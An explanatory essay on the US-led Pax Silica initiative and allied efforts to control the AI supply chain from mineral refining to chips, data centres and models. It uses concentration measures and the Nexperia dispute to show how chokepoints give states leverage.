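# Trusted technology ecosystems and allied control of the AI supply chain, from mines to chip factories to data centres

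## The supply chain behind AI and the idea of a trusted one

A trusted technology ecosystem is a network of states and firms that supply one another with the parts of a technology and try to keep rival states from controlling any of them. In artificial intelligence, the idea covers the whole AI stack, meaning the stages that produce an AI service: minerals, energy, chip-making, data centres, models and applications. A US-led group of governments wants trusted states to control every stage, mainly because it fears dependence on China. The group pursues this mainly through Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched on 12 December 2025. Its declaration is non-binding. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the department announced nine new signatories in June 2026,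 bringing the total to 22, including the European Commission.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed the initiative. CSIS's *Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (2026), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, records him listing the chain's layers as energy, minerals, components, machinery, manufacturing, data centres, models and apps. Some of these layers contain chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that one state or firm can hold up everything after them. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis from a Spanish think tank, reports more than 50 points in the chip chain where a single region controls over 65 per cent of the world market. A large market share does not create a chokepoint by itself, since buyers may be able to find or build a replacement quickly.

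### From ore to model

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks run on. Nvidia's data-centre chips are the best-known kind. Making an accelerator starts with mining quartz for the silicon, copper for the wiring and small amounts of many other metals. The equipment around the chip needs minerals too. Motors in factory machines, fans and disk drives use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, and magnets that must withstand heat also contain dysprosium or terbium, two of the heavier rare earths.

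Refining turns ore or industrial by-products into metal or compounds pure enough to use. Gallium, for instance, comes mostly from plants that process bauxite for aluminium, so a country can have gallium in the ground and produce none. Refining is a tighter chokepoint than mining for many critical minerals. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, China mines 69 per cent of the world's rare earths but refines almost 90 per cent. Much of the later processing also happens there, even when the ore comes from elsewhere.

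Specialist firms melt ultra-pure silicon, draw it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made. Chemical companies supply photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print patterns on the wafers. A design company lays out the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which translates the layout into masks, the stencils for those patterns. Most AI chip designers don't own a chip factory, known as a fab, so they send their files to a company that does.

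Inside the fab, a lithography machine uses the mask to project the pattern onto the coated wafer, and other machines etch, deposit and measure material. The cycle repeats layer by layer for months. A different fab makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Without it, the processor cannot get data fast enough. HBM capacity also limits how much of a model fits close to one processor, so engineers have to split larger models across several accelerators.

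Packaging plants then join the processor and memory into a single unit, and testers remove the defective ones. Assemblers mount the good units on boards and install the boards in servers with networking and cooling equipment. Data-centre operators connect thousands of these servers to one another and to a large supply of electricity. The result is compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. A developer uses compute once to train a model and again every time somebody runs it.

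In *Pax Silica* (2026), the transcript of a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg said that many chip companies know little about their supply chains a few steps back. They send out a design and receive a product, and do not necessarily learn where the minerals came from. He added that China's export controls had made companies start to care.

*Pax Silica* (Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, 2026), a paper for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, divides the supply chain into twelve steps, from mining to the assembly of finished electronics, and names the side with the advantage at each. The table below broadly follows that division and adds data centres and models.

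| Stage | What it produces | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Ores and concentrates | China for rare earths; for other minerals also Australia, Chile, Peru, the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| Refining | Pure metals and compounds | China |
| Wafers and speciality chemicals | Silicon discs, photoresists | Japan, South Korea |
| Chip design and EDA software | Circuit layouts | United States |
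| Lithography machines | Equipment that prints patterns | Netherlands |
| Other chip-making machines | Equipment that etches, deposits and measures | Japan, United States |
| Advanced fabrication | Processors | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | Processor and memory in one unit | Taiwan |
| Testing and basic packaging | Finished chips | China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore, Mexico |
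| Server assembly | Servers and racks | China for electronics in general; Taiwanese firms for AI servers |
| Data centres | Compute | United States, China |
| Frontier models (the most capable at a given time) | AI services | United States, China |

Any assessment of which countries lead each part of the supply chain depends on how the author classifies Taiwan. Byrappa and colleagues say the members of Pax Silica have the advantage in advanced fabrication and packaging, but a few pages later they write that Taiwan dominates both and had not signed the declaration. They are more convincing when they observe more broadly that the United States and its partners are strong where the work takes research and know-how, while China is strong where it takes scale, refining plants and low costs.

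### Denying rivals, building with partners

Governments can act on such a chain in two broad ways. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) calls them the "protect" and "promote" tracks of US policy. Protect measures deny rivals technology, mostly through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain buyers or places. Promote measures build supply with partners through investment, subsidies and preferential trade.

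The protect track is much older. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined a few years later. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on common lists of goods, and each enforced the lists through its own laws, some more strictly than others. In the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which US officials blamed for quieter Soviet submarines. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its weaker successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and leaves licensing decisions to each member.

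China's rise revived the idea. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the US government a firmer legal basis for controls on emerging technologies, including AI and advanced chips. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. Washington also pressed other governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment to spy or cut off service.

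In 2020 the State Department turned that campaign into a programme called the Clean Network, which asked partners to exclude Chinese firms from 5G, cloud services, app stores, undersea cables and the routing of data. Byrappa and colleagues regard it as the direct precursor of Pax Silica, because it was the first of these efforts to state the need for a defined network of allied partners. The Clean Network was far larger than Pax Silica, with more than sixty countries, including 26 of the EU's member states. Comparing their sizes is a little unfair to Pax Silica, because a supply coalition needs members with the capacity to produce something, while governments could join the Clean Network by promising not to buy certain products.

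A second proposal of the same year would have chosen partners by political system. In *Foreign Affairs*, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine called for a club of twelve "techno-democracies", including the United States, Japan, Germany, South Korea, India and Israel, that would coordinate on technology as the G7 does on the economy. No government founded the club, but much of the Biden administration's diplomacy reflected the idea that democracies should pool their technological strength against autocracies.

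The promote track grew quickly in 2022. That April, Janet Yellen, then US treasury secretary, popularised the word friend-shoring, which means moving supply chains to countries a government regards as reliable partners. The Biden administration launched the Minerals Security Partnership, in which mostly rich importing countries try to steer public and private money into mining and refining projects. It also worked to assemble coalitions of chip-making countries through the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a trade and supply-chain forum, and parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories. The so-called Chip 4 was meant to bring together the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

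Washington also added to the protect track during this period. In October 2022 it restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the Netherlands and Japan later tightened their own rules on the machines. In 2023 Washington moved to restrict American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The second Trump administration withdrew the framework.

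The two tracks can conflict, most clearly in the Diffusion Framework, which put India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the second tier. All three objected to a rule that, as they saw it, kept them at least a generation behind the frontier while Washington was courting them for capital, talent and logistics. The Atlantic Council attributes the friction to a habit of treating each layer of the supply chain separately, with different favoured partners for each, so that a country favoured in one layer ranked lower in the next. Pax Silica covers all the layers together and appears to choose members for what they can contribute: Japan and South Korea for manufacturing, Australia for minerals, the Emirates and Qatar for energy and money. The think tank also considers it more concerned with building an economic order among partners than with denying China technology.

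Others see the same initiative as mainly exclusionary. Byrappa and colleagues see its purpose as a "China-free" chain. The Elcano Royal Institute sees a new hierarchy between allies, who belong to the stack, and clients, who may buy from it on Washington's terms and would be supplied after allies in a disruption. These readings are compatible, because a coalition that decides to build refineries and fabs among its members also decides who does not get them.

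### "Free", "trusted" and "aligned"

The name officials give the group implies a test for joining it. "Free world" is a Cold War phrase that refers to a country's political system, but governments never applied it strictly. Portugal, for example, belonged to CoCom for two decades under a dictatorship. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived the phrase on 13 October 2025, days after China announced new export controls on rare earths. In a television interview reported in Fox Business' *Treasury Secretary Bessent accuses China of 'financing war'* (2025), he said the Chinese had pointed a bazooka at supply chains and at "the industrial base of the entire free world". He expected support "from the Europeans, from the Indians, from the democracies in Asia".

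The Chinese controls, however, applied to buyers everywhere, and in the same interview Bessent also called the dispute one between China and the rest of the world. At a CNBC event that week, he said the United States had to be self-sufficient or "sufficient with our allies", according to The Signal's *Bessent* (2025). He used three different names for the same side within a few days, so "free world" looks more like a rallying cry than a considered rule about membership.

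Helberg's language is different, and fairly consistent. In his launch statement, reproduced in Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026), he refers to "aligned partners" who build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* quotes the initiative's stated goals, which refer to "aligned nations". At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, he asked how governments could build "trusted AI ecosystems", according to Jewish Insider. When he says "free", he is often talking about markets. At CSIS, for example, he argued that there is no free trade when one country produces nearly all of the world's refined minerals.

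Helberg has gone further and played down political values outright. Qatar signed the declaration a month after Israel, and Helberg then said the two had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg* (2026) reports the remark and his testimony to a House committee on 24 February, where he described a road to normal relations between the two states "built not on the same ideology, but on shared supply chains". New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* quotes a more moral argument from his testimony, that Pax Silica should "outcompete coercive systems without becoming them".

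Officials used the language of freedom again in New Delhi four days before that hearing, when India signed the Pax Silica declaration. Helberg spoke of what happens "when free people join forces", as The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports. Sergio Gor, the US ambassador, described a group of nations that want technology to serve "free people and free markets" (Fortune, 2026). They probably chose these words because India takes pride in being the world's largest democracy. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, had signed the same declaration in January. Members of Congress use an even softer term. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, spoke at CSIS of "like-minded countries".

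Helberg came closest to explaining what "trusted" means in his talk at the Hudson Institute in January 2026. He called the signatories "the countries that we trust" and said the United States did not want to discover that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. Partners would need a shared understanding of what counts as critical infrastructure and sensitive technology, and safeguards against leaks to "entities of concern". These criteria concern ownership and conduct, not elections or courts. Asked about partners that had also done business with China, Helberg rejected a "purity test", saying anyone who applied one "would quickly run out of friends". He preferred to "trust but verify", and spoke of specific and fairly strict standards without listing them.

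Some stages of the supply chain also require more trust than others. At the same event, a journalist from Nikkei Asia asked whether mineral-rich countries with good relations with Beijing, such as Vietnam, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, were too uncommitted to join. Helberg answered that they probably were not, because minerals are "just not that sensitive" compared with semiconductor manufacturing. Five months later he named Kazakhstan among the next governments to sign and announced plans for a joint economic security zone there to protect mineral supplies.

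## What it means to control part of the chain

When officials talk about controlling a stage of the AI stack, they can mean any of five things. A company or state can own the firm that does the work. A state can have the plant on its territory, or it can have legal power over the firm or its technology. A firm can be the only supplier. A seller can keep the ability to cut off a product after selling it. Different parties often have these powers over the same stage, so a group of allies may control it in one sense and depend on a rival in another.

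### Five kinds of control

A firm's owner normally has the right to choose its managers and decide what it makes, but a court can suspend that right. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech owns the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia but has been unable to vote its shares since October 2025, when a Dutch court placed them under independent administration, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026).

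A domestic plant gives a government something it can inspect, subsidise or requisition, although the most valuable knowledge may stay abroad. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading maker of advanced processors, is building fabs in Arizona with American support. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*, an essay first published in Foreign Policy, these fabs will be a generation behind TSMC's Taiwanese ones even when all are running.

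A state can make extraterritorial rules, which apply to dealings between parties abroad, usually because the goods contain the state's technology or materials. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report from an American consultancy, describes an American and a Chinese example. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would force the Netherlands and Japan to stop their firms from servicing restricted chip-making machines in Chinese fabs. In October 2025 China announced that transferring magnets, or products containing them, anywhere in the world would require a Chinese licence if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the bill of materials. It then postponed the rule for a year. Rhodium doubts that Beijing could enforce it everywhere, but thinks the threat of enforcing it against chosen targets may be enough.

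ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Neither the Dutch nor the US government owns ASML, but the US government influences where it can sell its machines. ASML relies on two German firms that would be hard to replace, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers.

How much control a supplier keeps after a sale depends on the product. Chip-making machines need spare parts and maintenance, and without them Rhodium expects the machines in Chinese fabs to degrade and eventually fail. A company that runs a closed AI model on its own servers can cut off a customer at once, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded. Metals can't be recalled either, so a gallium supplier can only withhold future deliveries.

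In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier defines strong AI sovereignty as a stack made up only of domestic sources, and weak AI sovereignty as an arrangement that gives trusted allies some control over the stack. In a trusted ecosystem, each member accepts weak sovereignty so that the group as a whole can approach strong sovereignty.

### When a chokepoint gives leverage

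Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a state with authority over a hub in a global network can use other countries' reliance on that hub against them, which they call weaponised interdependence. *Weaponised interdependence* draws on research showing that large networks tend to produce a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. It disagrees with liberal scholars of international relations, who long thought that economic ties made coercion harder. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the best known of these scholars, argued that global networks have several hubs, that dependence runs in both directions and that imbalances shrink as other countries fill the gaps.

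"Weaponized Interdependence" describes two ways a state can use control of a network hub. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from it, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. Both require political authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let the government use that authority. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies met both conditions, so they could monitor transactions and exclude banks. On the internet, American law let the US government demand information from the companies at the centre, but the government had no comparable power to make them exclude other countries.

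Farrell and Newman studied only finance and the internet in detail, though they mentioned anecdotal evidence of the same pattern in supply chains. Extending their theory to minerals and chips is plausible, but the time needed to build a replacement matters more for physical goods than it did in the original theory. A payment network becomes more useful with every bank that joins, so a rival network starts at a serious disadvantage. A refinery doesn't gain much from having the same customers as everyone else, and another country can build one if it has enough time and money.

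The condition about institutions helps explain China's timing. China built its lead in minerals over three decades, but until recently it lacked the laws to exploit that lead. According to Rhodium, it moved quickly to create an export-control system around rare-earth magnets only in the past two years. Licensing also produces a modest panopticon effect, because applicants have to disclose who will use the goods. Farrell's later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, describes a world in which the United States must defend itself against other powers' chokepoints.

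Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, offers a stricter test in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026). He says a true chokepoint has three features. One country or a coalition of close allies has a near-monopoly, usually about 90 per cent of the market. Buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term. The controlling side can also hurt its target badly while suffering little itself.

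Medical masks failed the test on substitutes. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when Beijing kept supplies for its own people, American shelves emptied. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. Rare earths pass because of China's share of refining and the nine years it typically takes to open a mine. Fishman also compares the costs to each side. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024, while US Geological Survey researchers estimated that losing 30 per cent of the US supply of neodymium alone would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. China would lose more than export revenue, though, because an embargo would give buyers a reason to finance the mines and refineries that would end its advantage.

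Fishman makes the same point about American power, arguing that each use of a chokepoint encourages even countries that aren't targeted to look for a way around it. After the United States restricted Russian access to its financial system in 2014, China launched its own payment system, which now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries.

How a government should use a chokepoint therefore depends on its purpose. Fishman argues that to deter China from invading Taiwan, Washington should let China become more dependent on American technology and keep the threat of cutting it off in reserve. To weaken China before any invasion, Washington should withhold the technology now. These policies conflict, so "more control" is a clear goal only once a government has decided what the control is for.

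### Measuring exposure

Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding the squares. The result, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, runs from almost 0 for a market with many tiny suppliers to 1 for a monopoly. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

Rhodium puts South Korea's share of high-bandwidth memory at roughly 85 per cent and the United States' at 15 per cent. The index by country is therefore 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75. For germanium, a metal used in optical fibre, Rhodium puts China's share at about 79 per cent, based on a 2024 analysis of material flows. That share contributes 0.79², or about 0.62, to the index. The other 21 per cent adds almost nothing if many countries share it and about 0.04 if one country has it all, so the index is between 0.62 and 0.67. The European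 Commission put China's share at 83 per cent in its 2023 study of critical raw materials, which would give an index of 0.69 to 0.72.

By any of these figures, the HBM market is more concentrated than the germanium market. It is still safer for Washington, because the United States and South Korea make all HBM, while China makes most germanium. For China, germanium is the safer market. Concentration measures how few suppliers a market has, but a government also needs to know which suppliers are rivals.

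The answer also depends on who counts as one supplier. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. If the two Korean firms split their 85 per cent evenly, the index by company is 0.38. If the allies count as a single supplier, it is 1. A buyer worried about a factory fire should use the company figure, while one worried about a Korean export law should use the country figure. A Chinese chip designer should use the figure for the whole alliance.

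A second measure applies when inputs cannot replace one another. Suppose each unit of a product needs a₁ of one input and a₂ of another, and a factory has x₁ and x₂. The factory can make at most the smaller of x₁/a₁ and x₂/a₂. The input that is scarcest relative to need limits output, even if it is cheap and the others are plentiful.

China can make only as many AI processors as its scarcest component allows. Rhodium estimates that in 2027 Chinese fabs could make enough logic dies, the computing part of the chip, for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend processors on pessimistic assumptions and more than 6 million on optimistic ones. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which US rules bar foreign suppliers from selling to China. If, hypothetically, Huawei could get HBM for only 800,000 processors, it could finish only 800,000 in either case. Rhodium also projects that by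 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the US figure, but China cannot turn that power into compute without the chips.

A third measure is staying power, the time a buyer can continue as normal after supplies fall. It equals the stock divided by the monthly shortfall. A company with six months of normal use in its warehouse that loses 80 per cent of its supply can last 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5, months. If it also rations, cutting its use by 30 per cent, the shortfall falls from 80 to 50 per cent of normal use and the stock lasts a year.

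A new mine takes far longer. Rhodium cites an International Energy Agency estimate of roughly eight years for rare-earth projects outside China, slightly less than Fishman's nine. To get through eight years of an 80 per cent cut in supply without rationing, a buyer would need a stock worth 6.4 years of normal use. Stockpiles can therefore protect against a short embargo or give governments time to negotiate, but they cannot cover the whole time it takes to build a replacement.

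### Rhodium's index

Rhodium has tried to score the whole AI stack, comparing China with a group it calls the G7+, made up of the G7, all EU states, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. Unlike Pax Silica, the G7+ does not include India, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. Rhodium divides the stack into eight layers and uses market shares to score individual products from 0 to 4. It averages the product scores for each sublayer, then averages the sublayer scores for each layer. The semiconductor score, for instance, combines the scores for chip-making machines, materials and fabrication.

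The table gives Rhodium's verdict on each layer and one of its own findings that complicates it.

| Layer | Verdict | A complication |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | Germanium producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium could expand |
| Energy | China leads | Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | China made 40 per cent of older-generation chips in 2025 |
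| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | The United States alone had about 75 per cent of world AI compute in April 2025 |
| AI models | Parity | Every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 is American |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have sold about half of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | G7+ firms design most of the chips inside |
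| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | Eleven of the 20 most-used AI products in June 2026 were Chinese |

The verdict on raw materials is well founded. Rhodium counts China as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials, as did the International Energy Agency in its 2025 outlook, although Rhodium may have taken the figure from there. The verdict of parity in AI models is harder to interpret because it combines performance and adoption. Chinese models have trailed American ones in performance by three to fourteen months, but Chinese developers accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 31 per cent for American developers. A country that needs the best available model would therefore put the United States ahead, while one that needs a cheap model it can keep would favour China.

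Averages are also a poor guide to chokepoints. Suppose the G7+ scored 4 on each of nine inputs and 0 on a tenth. Its average would be 3.6, close to total dominance, but if every product needed the tenth input, China could stop production. The minimum score would describe that risk better than the mean. Neither measure accounts for stockpiles or replacement times, so a monopoly that competitors could break in a year would get the same score as one that would take them a decade to break.

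Adding the allies together also hides how much they depend on one another. Rhodium acknowledges that their China policies differ and that American leadership in AI chips depends on foreign factories and suppliers. The index is useful for seeing where each side is strong, but it measures the allies' potential if they act together and is little guide to what any one of them could do alone.

### Nexperia

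A dispute over control of Nexperia tested most of these ideas. The company, based in Nijmegen, makes some of the simplest chips on the market. It ships more than 110 billion components a year, including diodes and transistors that help run headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. It makes wafers in Europe, but before the dispute about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

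Nexperia's trouble began with American law. In June 2025, US officials warned the Dutch that the company could lose access to the American market if its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in his post, according to court papers quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang also founded Wingtech, which was already under US export restrictions. A new US regulation, the Affiliates Rule, was about to extend such restrictions to any firm at least half owned by restricted companies.

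On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His ministry announced the order on 12 October. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, but he did not nationalise the company. His stated reason, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), was that Zhang had improperly moved assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

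Some of Nexperia's board members brought a separate case, in which the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. China used its power over the plant in Dongguan to respond to the Dutch intervention. On 4 October, it restricted exports of the chips Nexperia produced in China, according to Just Auto.

Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Nissan said its supply would last until the first week of November, about a month after the Chinese measure, according to the news report *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers*. Honda shut a plant in Mexico on 28 October and halved production in Canada, Transport Topics reports. The parts supplier Bosch reduced work at two German plants and one in Portugal, where about 2,500 of 3,300 employees had their hours changed or went on unpaid leave, according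 to DIGITIMES.

Honda's finance chief told investors that the company had lost 110,000 vehicles in North America to the shortage, WardsAuto reports. *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports that Honda estimated the financial damage at 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. That was about half of Nexperia's revenue for the year, and Honda was only one customer. The scarcest-input rule explains the disproportion, because a car missing even one cheap transistor can't be finished.

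Market concentration did not indicate this risk. Nexperia's share of the markets it defines as its own was 9.8 per cent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Squaring that share adds less than 0.01 to the index. The company may have a larger share of particular components, but 9.8 per cent is far below the 90 per cent that Fishman associates with chokepoints. Carmakers could have bought similar parts elsewhere given time, but they had only weeks of stock and have to test and approve a new component before fitting it to a car.

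China lifted its block after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November as a conciliatory gesture. The supply chain stayed broken because the Dutch headquarters also had leverage over the Chinese plant, which needed its wafers. Headquarters stopped sending them and said the Chinese unit had refused to pay, according to a news report on LexisNexis. The Chinese unit then looked for other suppliers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reports its top executive's claim that the unit was mass-producing on larger, 12-inch wafers less than eleven months after losing the Dutch supply.

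Nexperia has since become two businesses in practice. It removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective 1 October 2025, and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, though its revenue hardly changed. It is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that a court in Dongguan has frozen Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries and assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan.

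On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million if it does, and allowed court-appointed officials to look for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials argue returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several major countries. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal force in China.

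Each party could stop another from using part of Nexperia, but none could run the whole company. Wingtech owned it, the Dutch authorities had power over its headquarters, China had power over its main packaging plant, and the United States could threaten its sales. In a count of allied chips, Nexperia's would be Dutch if classified by headquarters but Chinese if classified by ownership, and most would also be Chinese if classified by where they were finished.

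### Specialisation or self-sufficiency

The World Economic Forum essay argues that countries gain more from making one thing everybody needs than from trying to make everything. Its main example is ASML, a single company that gives a small country an effective veto over advanced chip-making. China, by contrast, has spent $150 billion, partly on copying ASML's technology, and remains several generations behind in advanced lithography.

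The argument about the cost of acquiring leverage is sound, but it leaves out who gets to use that leverage. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, American law would partly determine what a Dutch firm may do for its Chinese customers. Specialists also depend on their suppliers. China could retaliate against new limits on chip-making machines by withholding the tungsten, molybdenum or rare-earth magnets that the machines' makers need. It could then block production of the machines, while the Netherlands could block Chinese fabs from getting them.

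Some of the essay's other examples are weaker still. It praises the United Arab Emirates and Singapore for building language models suited to local languages, and Vietnam for attracting foreign manufacturers. These may be good policies, but the countries' customers could find alternatives fairly quickly, so the Emirates' Falcon model, like masks, is not a chokepoint by Fishman's test.

Self-sufficiency offers protection more than influence, and it is expensive. Rhodium cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing every Chinese component in Tesla's humanoid robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. China has paid such costs for years, with some results. Foreign firms still supply about three-quarters of its market for chip-making machines, but in the seven quarters after mid-2024 the five largest foreign suppliers' sales there fell at an annualised rate of 3 per cent, while the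 five largest Chinese suppliers' sales grew by 36 per cent. Rhodium considers China the only country with a credible path to making most of the stack by itself.

The main dispute is therefore over how long a specialist's advantage lasts. Fishman's reasoning suggests that restrictions speed up the search for substitutes. Rhodium thinks China will pursue substitutes anyway, so restraint would gain the allies little. Frazier expects countries to abandon weak sovereignty eventually, because depending on anyone else will become politically unacceptable as AI grows more important. Rhodium thinks most countries cannot afford to abandon it, and that separate national stacks would be too small to run efficiently.

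For a country the size of the Netherlands or South Korea, specialisation is probably the better choice, since full self-sufficiency is out of reach and an irreplaceable product at least gives other governments a reason to listen. The country also needs enough stock to survive retaliation and enough legal independence to decide when to withhold the product. South Korea's 85 per cent share of HBM gives Seoul leverage over American chip designers, who are from an allied country, as well as Chinese ones, and using it would do serious harm to either government.

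## What the members of Pax Silica have agreed

The governments in Pax Silica have produced three short texts, each signed by a different group of governments: the Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025, a statement on AI policy in June 2026 and the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. They have not written rules about when to use the leverage that allies hold over the supply chain. South Korea, for example, could withhold memory chips, the Netherlands lithography machines and the United States design software. Allies who wanted to control the whole AI stack together would need such rules, and a promise not to use this leverage on one another.

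### The Declaration of 12 December 2025

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the original Declaration in full. The signatories encourage partnerships in eight areas: software applications and platforms, frontier models, networks, compute and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport logistics, the refining and processing of minerals, and energy. The list covers nearly the whole AI stack but leaves out mining, although the Declaration elsewhere mentions critical minerals among the things the AI boom will need.

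The Declaration mentions AI repeatedly but semiconductors only once, as Bhandari (2026) points out in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India. Many commentators nonetheless took the Declaration for a pact about chips.

The signatories want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and find suppliers "committed to fair market practices". They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This access is the main benefit on offer to a country that makes few chips or models of its own.

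Pax Silica's members object to dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) and to state-backed overcapacity (subsidised factories able to make far more than the market needs). Both complaints are common in Western disputes with China, which the Declaration never names. In response, the signatories intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate", which leaves each government free to choose its own tariff or subsidy, or to do nothing.

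The signatories promise to cooperate on investment security, which would normally include screening foreign purchases of sensitive companies. They also see a need to coordinate enforcement of their own policies for protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "countries or entities of concern". Export controls are the obvious example of such a policy, but the text does not use the term. The wording is firmest on data centres, fibre-optic cables and other networks, where the signatories seek to build "only" trusted ones, free from the control of those countries and entities.

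The Declaration is not binding. A Lithuanian government note on joining states that it is not a treaty and creates no rights or obligations under international or national law. The Declaration also provides no budget, secretariat or voting procedure. If one signatory cut off another's supply of memory chips, the affected country would have no clause to invoke and no panel to hear the dispute. CoCom had no treaty either, but it did have common lists of controlled goods.

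The Declaration also does not define a trusted partner or explain who may join. In practice, the United States issues the invitations. The American ambassador in New Delhi announced India's invitation, and a second Lithuanian government paper describes the United States inviting "like-minded" states to sign both the Declaration and a separate agreement on critical minerals.

### A softer version

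The Lithuanian government's website also carries a different version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*. It has twelve paragraphs because the one invoking President Trump, who had urged the United States to build lasting economic alliances, was removed. Most of the remaining text is identical, but the passages that alluded to China are weaker.

| Subject | Original, December 2025 | Version on the Lithuanian site |
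|---|---|---|
| Dependence | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Overcapacity | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Unfair practices | Those "of third countries" | No mention of whose |
| Enforcing technology policies | "coordinating the enforcement" | "cooperation on the enforcement" |
| Threats to technology and infrastructure | "countries or entities of concern" | No mention of who poses them |
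| Networks | "only trusted information networks", outside the control of countries or entities of concern | "trusted information networks" |

These edits change what signatories agree to. A country can depend excessively on any supplier, including American cloud companies, but a dependency is coercive only if someone is doing the coercing. Without the word "only", a government could build a trusted network and still keep Chinese equipment in another. Cooperation on enforcement also commits governments to less than coordination would, which matters to those that want to decide for themselves on export licences and foreign investment.

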